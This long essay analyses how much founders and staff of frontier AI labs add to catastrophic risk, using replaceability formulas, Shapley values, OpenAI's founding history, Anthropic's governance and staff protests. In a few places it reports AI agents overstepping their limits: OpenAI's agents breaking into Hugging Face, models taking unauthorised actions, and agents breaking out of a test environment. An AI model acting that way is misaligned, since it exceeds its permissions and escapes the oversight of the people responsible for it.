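The job can also change. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging people who applied for risk-reducing jobs to try out for other ones. And a safety job lasts only as long as the employer wants it to. OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in autumn 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, when it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak and colleagues say they worked within the company's norms, and they fear that former colleagues are now less willing to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders. If they are right, the dismissals made other people's safety jobs less useful too.

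Concentrating on one's own job can also become a way to avoid thinking about the lab. Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon's description of colleagues at Anthropic who had accepted the race as inevitable and tried only to do their own work as safely as possible. Benton describes safety researchers who feel trapped because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. Carlsmith's position does not require such fatalism. He thinks everyone who works at Anthropic should face the danger directly, and he would be prepared to leave if he decided joining had been a mistake.

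Finally, taking a job at a lab suggests approval of it. Carlsmith tried to limit this by publishing a long account of his disagreements with Anthropic, but few employees do that. In an online discussion, a critic argued that cheerful interviews with safety researchers give listeners the false impression that scientists have the race under control. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that audiences should assume that anyone representing a large company is not fully speaking their mind. The researcher admitted that some people would still get the wrong impression from a podcast, but thought this was acceptable and hard to prevent without avoiding such topics altogether. But if a researcher believes that the race should stop and keeps quiet about it to stay in the job, the false reassurance is one of the job's effects and should be weighed along with the research.

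## Whether the lab, or the work, would have existed anyway

A founder can argue that somebody else would have started a similar lab, and an engineer that somebody else would have taken the job. If they are right, each of them does less harm, though the reduction is not necessarily the same for both. Whether the argument also excuses them is a separate question about blame.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a lab adds H to the probability of a catastrophe, including the effect of an extra competitor on how careful its rivals are. Let q be the chance that someone else would have founded a similar lab if this founder had not, and let H′ be the risk which that other lab would have added. With probability 1 − q, nobody else would have done it, so the founder adds the whole of H. With probability q, somebody would have, and the founder adds only the difference between the two labs. On average, the founder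 adds

(1 − q)H + q(H − H′),

which simplifies to H − qH′.

An employee in a capabilities job joins a lab that exists either way. What matters is how much of its work the employee does, and how much of that work the next candidate would have done instead. If the risk grows in proportion to the lab's output, the employee adds

share of output × H × (1 − r),

where r is the replacement's productivity as a fraction of the employee's.

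In an example with invented numbers, a lab adds one percentage point of risk (H = 1). There was an 80% chance that someone else would have founded a similar lab, which would have added 0.9 points. The founder therefore adds 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28 points. An employee who does 0.1% of the lab's work, and whose replacement would be 80% as good, adds 0.0002 points. A star researcher who does 2% of the work, and whose replacement would be half as good, adds 0.01 points. The founder therefore does as much harm as 28 such researchers or 1,400 such employees.

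If the other lab would have added 1.5 points, the founder's contribution becomes 1 − 0.8 × 1.5 = −0.2 points. In that case, founding the lab made the world safer, even though the lab itself is dangerous. Anthropic's founders were making this kind of bet. The table gives the founder's contribution in percentage points for several values of q and H′, with H = 1 throughout.

| Chance that someone else would have founded a similar lab | H′ = 0.9 | H′ = 1.1 | H′ = 1.5 |
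|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.12 | −0.20 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.01 | −0.35 |

Founding this lab cannot lower the risk if the other lab would have been no more dangerous, even if somebody was certain to found the other one. At best, it adds no harm. To claim that they did good, founders have to argue that the alternative was both likely and worse. If the chance that somebody would have founded the other lab is 80% (q = 0.8), that lab has to be more than 25% worse. At q = 0.5, it has to be more than twice as bad.

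Nobody can measure most of these numbers. H is very uncertain because, in the race models, one more lab adds 33 percentage points of risk in some cases and none in others. Both q and H′ describe a lab that never existed. Managers may be able to estimate an employee's share of the work, and they know who their second choice was, but they never find out how well that person would have done the job.

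H cancels out when one compares a founder with an employee of the same lab. If the alternative lab would have been 0.9 times as dangerous as this one, the founder in the example does 1,400 times as much harm as the ordinary employee, whether H is 10 percentage points or 0.01. The ratio is also fairly robust to q, falling to 950 if q is 90% and rising to 2,750 if q is 50%. It is much more sensitive to H′. If q is 90% and the alternative lab would have been only 10% more dangerous than this one, the founder does no more harm than the star.

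H also depends on what the staff would otherwise have been doing, as Carlsmith pointed out about Anthropic. Many of OpenAI's first researchers had offers from Google or Facebook, so a good part of their research would probably have happened anyway at another company. OpenAI's founders mainly changed who did it, how openly they did it, and whom they competed with.

### Contributions that do not add up

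In the example, 1,000 ordinary employees do all of the lab's work. Each adds 0.0002 points of risk, for a total of 0.2 points. But if all 1,000 refused to work there and nobody replaced them, there would be no lab, and the full 1 point of risk would disappear. So the employees' individual contributions add up to a fifth of the risk they create as a group.

The sum can also be too large. If a lab needed two founders and would have failed without either of them, each made 100% of the difference, and together they made 200%. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) collects related puzzles. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at about the same time, so neither made any difference to whether people have it. In another, hypothetical example, ten people each make a copy of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 freely available, and the first copy does all the damage. Each can truthfully say that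 the other nine would have done the damage anyway, so by this reasoning nobody did any harm.

Sempere prefers to divide the total using Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory. Each person's share is the average of what they add when they join, taken over every order in which the people involved could have joined. If a lab needs both of its two founders, whoever joins second completes it and so adds all of the harm. Each founder is second in half of the orders, so each gets 50%. If either founder could have managed alone, whoever joins first adds all of the harm, and each again gets 50%. In the GPT-2 example, each of the ten people gets a tenth of the damage.

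The same method can divide a lab's harm between a founder and the staff. Suppose the lab can't exist without its one founder, and 1,000 employees each do a thousandth of the work. Employees who arrive before the founder add nothing, because there is no lab for them to work in. When the founder arrives, the lab starts up with everyone already waiting, on average half the staff, so the founder's share is 50%. The employees split the other 50%, which is 0.05% each, or a thousandth of the founder's share. If the lab needs two founders, each gets a third and the whole staff splits the remaining third.

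Sempere gives a hiring example that supports the same conclusion. An organisation has one position and three equally good applicants with nothing else to do. The method gives the organisation 75% of the value of the work and each applicant 8.3%. With seven applicants, the organisation gets 87.5% and each applicant less than 2%. Sempere concludes that much of a job's impact goes to whoever created it. In a new lab, that person is usually a founder.

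But in this example all three applicants get 8.3%, including the two who did not get the job. A Shapley value measures how much a person could have contributed in various combinations of people, which is a reasonable way to divide a profit but an odd way to describe harm. It could assign part of the harm done by OpenAI to somebody who could have founded a similar lab in 2015 but chose not to.

Shapley values can also be a bad guide to action. Suppose two donors can jointly fund a project worth 15 units of good, or each fund a separate one worth 10. If they decide together, they should choose the separate projects, which are worth 20 in total. A donor who takes credit for the whole joint project will wrongly prefer it, since 15 is more than 10, while a donor who counts only their Shapley value of 7.5 will choose correctly. But if the first donor has already paid for half of the joint project,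 the second does more good by completing it, which adds 15 units, than by funding something else, which adds 10. A donor who still counts only 7.5 units for completing it will choose wrongly. Defenders of Shapley values reply that one should treat choices already made as fixed, and divide only what the remaining people decide. That seems right, but for the second donor it amounts to asking what difference their own decision makes.

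A person offered a job at OpenAI today is in the second donor's position. The founders' decision is long past, so the applicant should ask what changes if they accept. People considering founding a lab together are in a different position because none of them has committed yet. Sempere imagines twenty people who could each be an indispensable part of a project worth 100, or each do something separate worth 10. If each counts the whole 100 as their own, they all join, and the world gets 100 instead of the 200 they could have produced separately. Cofounders of a careful lab could make the same mistake if each takes credit for all the good it will do and forgets what the others would have done instead.

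### Why OpenAI's founders wanted a rival to Google

OpenAI's founding is the best-documented case for judging how likely an alternative lab was, because Musk later sued his cofounders and the court released many of their emails. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on LessWrong, begins with Altman's message to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf and the people who built it would receive startup-like pay.

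A month later he proposed that the new lab start with seven to ten people, try to create the first general AI, and use it to give individuals more power, since he thought the future would be safest if many people had the technology. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". Musk agreed to all of it.

Musk had his own reasons for distrusting Google. He testified that when he asked its cofounder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity, Page said that would be fine as long as the AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Musk told the court that this was why OpenAI exists. He was still worried after the launch, writing in February 2016 that DeepMind, which Google owned, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

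OpenAI's founders thought powerful AI was coming whatever they did, but they did not expect anyone else to found an independent rival to Google. If they had, they would have had much less reason to found one themselves. So even if powerful AI was inevitable, it does not follow that OpenAI was. The founders set out to change who would build AI first, and if they claim to have succeeded, they cannot easily also claim that they made no difference.

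Few people would have tried to found a frontier AI lab in 2015. Wang (2026) reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates* that Altman testified he almost did not start OpenAI because Google's lead made it seem hopeless. Musk thought that announcing $100 million would make the lab sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook, and told his cofounders to announce $1 billion. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone on the team to kill the project, and proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A founder with less funding might have lost the team before it started work.

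Even some insiders did not expect OpenAI to last as a serious competitor. In January 2018 Musk wrote that it was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy, who by then worked for Musk at Tesla, thought it was burning cash and could not raise enough to compete. He suggested attaching it to Tesla, the only option he could see that might reach Google's scale within a decade. Eight years later, OpenAI was worth $852 billion. If people who knew the lab this well doubted it could compete, there cannot have been many investors ready to fund another one.

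Other evidence suggests that the work would have been done anyway. In the same email, Karpathy argued that progress came mainly from computing power, data and infrastructure, that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s, and that Google could copy any published advance almost immediately. If he was right, the work would sooner or later have gone to whoever had the most computers. Other large companies also wanted to be in the field. Facebook was paying $800,000 a year to a researcher OpenAI hoped to hire. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that Microsoft wanted a view of new developments in AI because Google was leaving it behind.

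Much therefore depends on what counts as a similar lab. It seems quite likely that Facebook, Microsoft or somebody else would eventually have competed with DeepMind at the frontier. It seems much less likely that another independent lab would have appeared by about 2016, bet heavily on large language models, and released a chatbot that made everyone else hurry. A corporate rival might also have arrived years later than OpenAI did, and q in the formula does not measure delay. If OpenAI's founders brought a second serious competitor into the race five years early, they made more difference than their long-run replaceability suggests.

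People also disagree about how much OpenAI's founding depended on Musk's quarrel with Page. One commenter on the emails thought history had "turned on a knife edge", and that clearer communication between the two men might have prevented OpenAI. Another guessed that Musk would have found some other reason to build AI himself, because people like him and Altman want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it better than anyone else. If the second commenter is right, OpenAI was less of an accident, but its founders would still have been hard to replace, because few people with that temperament also had the money and contacts.

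### Who was indispensable to OpenAI

The trial, held in Oakland in April and May 2026, was partly an argument about which founder had mattered. Musk told the court that OpenAI wouldn't exist without him, according to TechRadar's *‘Without me, OpenAI wouldn’t exist,’ says Elon Musk* (2026). He also claimed to have come up with the idea and the name, recruited the key people and provided all the initial funding, according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, replied that his clients "had the nerve to go on and succeed without him" (Fortune, 2026). Both men could be right, since a founder who was essential in 2015 might not have been by 2018.

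Musk's claim to the idea of OpenAI is weak. The earliest proposal in the emails is Altman's, and Musk answered that it was "probably worth a conversation". They may have discussed it before, but Musk does not seem to have thought of it alone.

His claim about money is stronger. He promised to cover any part of the $1 billion that others didn't provide. He gave $38 million, and Altman testified that he had given more than $20 million, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. But Musk's promise probably mattered more than the money he gave, because it allowed a nonprofit that did not yet exist to make credible offers to people Google and Facebook also wanted to hire.

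Two founders claimed credit for recruiting Sutskever, then a leading researcher at Google. Musk testified that he did it, and that Page never spoke to him again. Brockman said, according to Local News Matters, that Sutskever kept agreeing and then wavering until Brockman got a yes by text message just before the launch. The emails fit Brockman's account of the last step, because Musk was still asking Altman that day whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", but they don't show who had persuaded Sutskever to consider leaving. Sutskever testified that he had turned down $6 million a year from Google, so a good salary alone can't have been enough to recruit him.

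OpenAI survived Musk's departure, but with difficulty. According to The Mendocino Voice, Altman testified that Musk stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million after failing to get control of a proposed for-profit company, which left OpenAI very short of money. Altman and Brockman raised about $50 million from charitable donors, which was not nearly enough. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that people wondered whether the lab could raise money without him. OpenAI then set up a for-profit arm and took money from Microsoft. Musk testified that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was involved only because of him, but Scott, who examined OpenAI for Microsoft before it invested, had never spoken to Musk.

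So OpenAI found another source of money, but that source changed the lab. A donor who wants nothing back and a company that wants products will push a lab in different directions. For a funder, as for a founder, it therefore matters whether somebody else would have paid and what they would have wanted in return.

The court did not decide who had been indispensable. On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed his claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jurors did not rule on the merits. The merits concerned whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

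On the most plausible reading of the evidence, OpenAI needed several people in 2015. Without Musk's promise, it might have lost its researchers to DeepMind. Without Altman, there might have been no plan, and without Brockman, Sutskever might not have joined. If all three were indispensable, each made 100% of the difference, and each has a Shapley value of one third, counting only these three. None of them could then reduce his contribution by pointing to the other two, because they could not have founded OpenAI without him.

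But Musk might have built a lab without the others. Josh Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI in its early years and now its chief futurist, described a meeting in February 2018 at which Musk explained to the staff why he was leaving. Achiam thought Musk wanted to race towards AGI because he feared what somebody else might do with it, and told him this was unsafe. Musk called him a jackass. Achiam has a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million, so his testimony should be treated with some caution. If Achiam was right, the alternative to OpenAI might have been a more reckless lab at Tesla, and H′ would have been larger than H. Musk eventually founded xAI, which was not a nonprofit. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that he acknowledged this in the same court testimony in which he argued that AI had to be kept away from people trying to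 make money on it.

### What the later labs show

Many people have founded labs since 2015, which seems to suggest that founders are easy to replace and that someone else would have started a lab if OpenAI's founders had not. Besides xAI, Anthropic and this year's neolabs, Axios lists Periodic Labs, an AI-for-science company led by former OpenAI researcher William Fedus, and a startup by Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist.

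But many of these labs exist because of OpenAI. Their founders learned to train large models at OpenAI, met their future colleagues there and gained the reputations that later attracted investors. Some also left because they disliked how OpenAI was run. These labs are therefore not independent evidence that OpenAI would have existed anyway.

The founding dates also suggest that the first labs led people to start others. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded about five years apart, but at least one prominent new lab has appeared every year since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. If founders had been plentiful all along, the labs would probably be spread more evenly over time.

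That pattern may also have arisen because computing power was getting cheaper and models were getting better throughout the period, which would have made founding a lab more attractive even without OpenAI's example. LeCun, Silver and Dean came from Meta and Google, and could have left to start companies without OpenAI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified as an expert for Musk, argued that the economic value of AGI gives companies an enormous incentive to be first. That incentive does not depend on any one founder. Both explanations are probably partly right, but there is no way to measure how much each contributed.

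Founders are easier to replace now than they were in 2015. Investors know what a frontier lab is and how much one might be worth, and hundreds of people have the experience to run one. But frontier labs are still expensive, and if investors will fund only a limited number, a founder who raises a billion dollars may take the place of another who would have raised it.

Choosing between founding a neolab and joining a leading lab means comparing two different labs, so H no longer cancels out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a leading lab adds five percentage points of risk and a neolab adds 0.1. If there is a 90% chance that an equally dangerous neolab would have taken its place, the neolab's founder adds 0.01 points. A star researcher who does 2% of the leading lab's work, and whose replacement would be half as good, adds 0.05 points, five times as much as the founder. An employee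 who does 0.1% of the work, and whose replacement would be 80% as good, adds 0.001 points, a tenth as much as the founder. So for a few exceptional researchers, joining a leading lab may now do more harm than founding a neolab, unless the neolab catches up.

### Whether staff are replaceable

Employees arguably make little difference. Labs are prestigious and pay very well, so many good people apply. If someone turns down an offer, the lab will probably soon hire someone else.

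80,000 Hours does not think this argument is strong. Hiring is imperfect, but a lab that offers someone a job has judged them better than the next candidate, and if the work is harmful, doing it better causes more harm. Labs' high salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that they are short of talent, in which case another skilled person increases how much work gets done. 80,000 Hours adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor in the decision.

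A job offer is evidence that the candidate is better than the runner-up, but often not much better. Suppose an applicant scores 10% higher than the runner-up, and such differences are half ability and half luck on the day. The applicant should then expect to be about 5% better, so the replacement is roughly 95% as good. In the first example, an ordinary employee with a replacement this good would add 0.00005 points of risk instead of 0.0002. The offer rules out the employee making no difference, but the difference may be very small.

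High salaries are also ambiguous evidence of how much better a researcher is than the runner-up. If OpenAI is worth $852 billion, a researcher who would make it 0.001% more valuable than the runner-up would is worth an extra $8.5 million to the company, so it could make sense to pay millions of dollars for someone very slightly better. Salaries also rise when several labs bid for the same person, which shows that such researchers are scarce but not how far behind the next candidate is.

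A better argument is based on how quickly a lab can replace someone who declines a job. A lab with one vacancy and several qualified applicants will fill it even if one of them drops out. But a lab that hires everyone who meets its standard has no runner-up, so if one person declines, it has one employee fewer until it finds another. In that case r is close to zero, and the ordinary employee in the first example adds 0.001 points, five times the original figure. This probably describes experienced researchers and engineers better than people in marketing or human resources, whom a lab can recruit from almost any industry.

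The formula also leaves out what happens to the runner-up, who may well do the same kind of work at a rival lab. That fills a vacancy there, so somebody else has to look elsewhere, perhaps at a third lab. If everyone in this chain ends up at a frontier lab, the industry has gained a whole worker, even though each lab could say that it would have filled the job anyway. If the last person in the chain leaves to write software for a bank, the industry has gained only the difference between the newcomer's work and what that last person would have done. The effect of entering the field therefore depends less on who would have taken the particular job than on whether one more person ends up working on frontier AI. An engineer who moves from one lab to another adds much less to the industry.

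Early employees are harder to replace than later ones. When OpenAI was two months old, Brockman described Ian Goodfellow, then at Google, as one of the top two scientists in the field whom OpenAI had not yet hired, and Musk told him to offer whatever it took. DeepMind made counteroffers to the whole founding team, which it would have had little reason to do if OpenAI could easily have found another team. Early employees did a large share of the small lab's work, and their reputations attracted the next recruits. This changed as the lab grew. In September 2017 Musk suggested to Brockman and Sutskever that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, on the grounds that once OpenAI is on track to build AGI, "the company will be much more important than any individual".

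Replaceability reduces the good that people do as well as the harm. If the next candidate for a safety job would have been 80% as good, the person who takes it can claim only a fifth of the benefit of the research. An employee who thinks their capabilities work is harmless because somebody else would have done it should discount safety work in the same way. This discount doesn't apply to a job that the lab would otherwise have left empty. 80,000 Hours reports that some safety jobs are very hard to fill because they need technical skill, often years of experience, and a thorough understanding of the risks.

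A replacement may also do the same job differently. One engineer might report a dangerous result that another would ignore, or fix a security hole without being asked. A careful engineer in a capabilities job can therefore argue, as founders do, that the alternative was worse. But the engineer's care has to make up for the extra capabilities they produce, and it can do so only if the lab gives them room to be careful.

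## Who can change a lab's direction

A careful employee's influence over a lab depends partly on the founders' earlier choices of its legal form, its first directors and investors, and the people who would hire everyone else. But founders can lose control of a lab, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff proved more powerful than its board.

### What founders fix early

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit kept control when OpenAI later added a for-profit arm. Salib (2024) writes in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that most of the directors had no financial stake in the company. The board's main duty was to ensure that AGI was safe, and it could dismiss the chief executive.

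Anthropic's founders began with a public benefit corporation and added the Long-Term Benefit Trust when a funding round closed in 2023. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees received a special class of stock that let them elect a growing number of directors. Rules like these are easier to write at the start, when few people own shares that the rules might make less valuable, than later, when investors have to agree to them.

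The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies provides some of the best evidence that founders' early choices last. From the mid-1990s, James Baron, Michael Hannan and colleagues followed nearly 200 young technology firms in Silicon Valley. They asked how the founders had originally meant to run each firm, including what would make people stay, what sort of people to hire, and how much to rely on formal rules. Years later, the founders' answers still helped predict how many managers and administrators a firm employed. When leaders changed the original model, more people left, especially those who had been there longest.

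The project studied how firms manage people, not how much risk they take, and most of its firms were far smaller than today's labs. Still, OpenAI's history fits the pattern. OpenAI changed from a research nonprofit into a company that sells products, and many of its longest-serving people left, including Dario Amodei's group and Sutskever. They also had other reasons for leaving, so this evidence is only suggestive.

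### How founders lose control

When OpenAI's other founders refused to give Musk control, he could only leave and stop donating. That pushed the lab towards Microsoft, which was not the change he wanted.

Musk kept control of xAI while nine of its 12 founders left by March 2026, according to Tangermann's *Elon Musk Says He’s Epically Screwed Up at xAI*. Musk wrote that the company "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. He also went back to promising candidates xAI had once turned down. The departures evidently hurt xAI, but the people who left had no say in what replaced their work.

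Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab raised about $2 billion in July 2025 and lost several founders within months. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta late that year. In January 2026 two more cofounders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. In *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, Kahn and Goldman (2026) quote a former OpenAI researcher who thought the departures had more to do with money than anything else. They add that new labs may also struggle to get enough chips, and that some staff had found the company's product plans unclear. Lilian Weng, another cofounder, later returned to OpenAI too.

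Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* suggests that AI founders leave so readily because many are researchers at heart, the labs build similar products, and almost every AI company looks valuable, so leaving one rarely means giving up a fortune. This is a problem for anyone who founds a lab to run it carefully, because the cofounders who shared that intention may be working for a competitor a year later, while the lab continues under the control of whoever holds the votes.

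### Who can remove the head of Anthropic

Anthropic changed its voting rules when it went public in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes the new rules. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and a general vote of shareholders elects the other three. A company owned by seven of Anthropic's cofounders casts 50.1% of that general vote through a single special share, so the founders can fill those three seats even if every other shareholder objects. Amazon, Google and several chip suppliers own shares with no vote on general matters.

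The seven founders decide by majority how to use their share. Ben Mann is not one of them, although Anthropic told Dina (2026) that "it's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

If the trustees decided that Dario Amodei should no longer be chief executive, they could not dismiss him themselves. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the company's filing as reported in Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). The board could dismiss him, and the Trust's four directors would form a majority if they all agreed. If they refused, the trustees could replace them, because the Trust can generally remove the directors it elects, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Amodei could still remain on the board, since the founders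 control his seat.

The founders and employees together may be able to overrule the Trust, as Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees other than the cofounders now get a special class of stock that lets them vote only on certain matters. Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could remove the trustees, a provision that Fried and Reiter (2026) call a "kill switch" in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*.

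Vacancies also weaken the Trust. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), one of the Trust's four board seats was empty in October 2026. The remaining directors could therefore have split three against three. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive would have broken the tie unless he had a conflict of interest, as he presumably would in a vote on his own dismissal.

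The founders' power can also end. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, explains that founders can lose their place in the group if they quit, die, sell too many shares or do something that justifies removal. Once two or fewer founders or their successors remain, the special share starts to lapse. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after enough founders leave, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

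For now, the founders are unusually free to disappoint investors, and they have sometimes done so. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding security flaws. It also chose not to build image and video generators, which would sell well, so it could use its computing power for research and safety.

But votes do not protect the founders from competitors or creditors. Anthropic has already dropped its pledge to pause alone, and by Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, it expects to fall behind its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. According to Zinner, it also had about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the 12 months after September 2026, out of roughly $900 billion over a longer period. Nearly all of that is for computing power and related buildings and equipment. The listing left Anthropic with enough cash to pay the first year's bills.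 But if the founders stopped training new models, the company would still owe most of the rest and would have less to sell to pay it.

### OpenAI's five days without Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors, including his cofounder Sutskever, voted to remove him. The board also removed Greg Brockman, another cofounder, as chairman, and he resigned the same day.

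The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman. But Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computers, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to go to Microsoft unless the directors brought Altman back and resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late the following Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

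The staff's threat to leave was decisive in restoring a founder. The board could replace one executive, but it could not run a lab that had lost nine-tenths of its people. Microsoft mattered almost as much, because its offer meant employees could threaten to leave without risking being out of work. Microsoft also needed the employees, since it would otherwise have gained only two executives.

Employees who cared about safety still had reasons to sign the letter. The directors never gave the staff a clear example of what Altman had concealed, so many employees probably thought the board was wrecking the company for no good reason. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company fell apart. Some may have signed because their colleagues were signing. Leopold Aschenbrenner,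 a safety researcher who thought the board should resign but disliked the letter's terms, later described pressure to sign.

Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, argues in the paper with Reiter that the people OpenAI had appointed to guard its mission harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. One failure does not show that such boards always fail, and directors who explained themselves better might have kept more of the staff on their side. Still, the defeat had lasting effects. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's nonprofit foundation can now appoint every director of the company, and that the foundation's safety committee can veto safety decisions. But Altman chose the company's current board, and nearly every director of the foundation also sits on it. Fried does not think the directors' mission constrains them any more than it did in 2023.

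The law professors Fan and Nguyen want the law to require every AI startup's board to have a safety committee. That would give some directors a clear duty to object. OpenAI's directors already had the authority to object in 2023, but they lacked a staff that would stay if they used it. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's charter recognises much the same alliance of founders and employees that defeated OpenAI's board.

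### What staff have asked for

Employees who wanted OpenAI to be more careful had much less success. In 2023 the company created a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI more capable than people. It publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power. In May 2024 both leaders resigned. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had left in April after failing to persuade Altman to put safety first.

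OpenAI responded to the resignations by disbanding Superalignment. Salib took the resignations as a warning, arguing that people who feared AI would hardly leave the best place to make it safer unless OpenAI had given up on the task. That argument is a little too strong, because neither Leike nor Sutskever gave up the work. Leike soon joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded his own lab. The resignations may have done some good inside OpenAI, since its board created a safety committee about two weeks later. But OpenAI had also just begun training its next leading model, which was a reason to create one anyway.

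Kokotajlo did get one rule changed. When he left, OpenAI asked him to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Under the terms, he would lose shares he had already earned if he didn't sign, but he refused. Journalists reported the terms in May, and within days Altman had apologised and OpenAI had dropped them and begun to release former employees from their promises. The cause is fairly clear here, because OpenAI acted only after the terms became public. OpenAI also had to give up very little to make the change.

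On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, which became known as "right to warn". Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously. The signatories asked AI companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to support open criticism, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also wanted protection for people who published confidential information about risks after other ways of raising concerns had failed. An OpenAI researcher objected that this would let safety staff disclose whatever they saw fit, and that product teams would stop inviting them to meetings.

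The labs did not adopt the whole list. But in 2025 California passed a law that protects some lab employees who report catastrophic risks and requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. The signatories had asked for very similar measures, and their letter probably helped. Campaigners and legislators had also been working on such protections, so the signatories can claim only part of the credit.

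*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter of July 2026, had far more support, and its signatories asked less of the labs. Dario Amodei signed on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories wanted the US government's help in case a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They did not ask their employers to slow down. OpenAI welcomed the idea in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Because the chief executive of a leading lab signed the letter, it is little evidence of whether staff can make a lab act against its leaders' wishes.

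OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some training that summer, partly in response to the concerns behind the letter, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). But they paused to investigate incidents in which their own models had taken unauthorised actions, and those incidents alone seem enough to explain the pauses. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), on 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause, on 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken out of a test environment, and the letter came a week later. The same events probably prompted both the letter and the pauses. OpenAI also didn't stop for long, since on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

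Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 7 September 2026, after three years researching model training there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not really understood the stakes, while Anthropic's had but were "locked in a race to get there first". In effect, he wanted the labs to stop racing.

Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time two senior people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In *The AI Tipping Point*, Perrigo (2026) credits Coxon's resignation with drawing public attention to AI safety, and later that month Amodei called for a slowdown. Anthropic had already asked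 in June for a way to pause, so Coxon can't have given it the idea. He may well have made it harder for the company to stop at that request, though nobody has shown that his departure delayed a model.

Staff have had more success opposing a single contract. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and some of them resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it withdrew that promise in 2025. In 2026 nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* noted that both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had turned down.

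### What holds staff back

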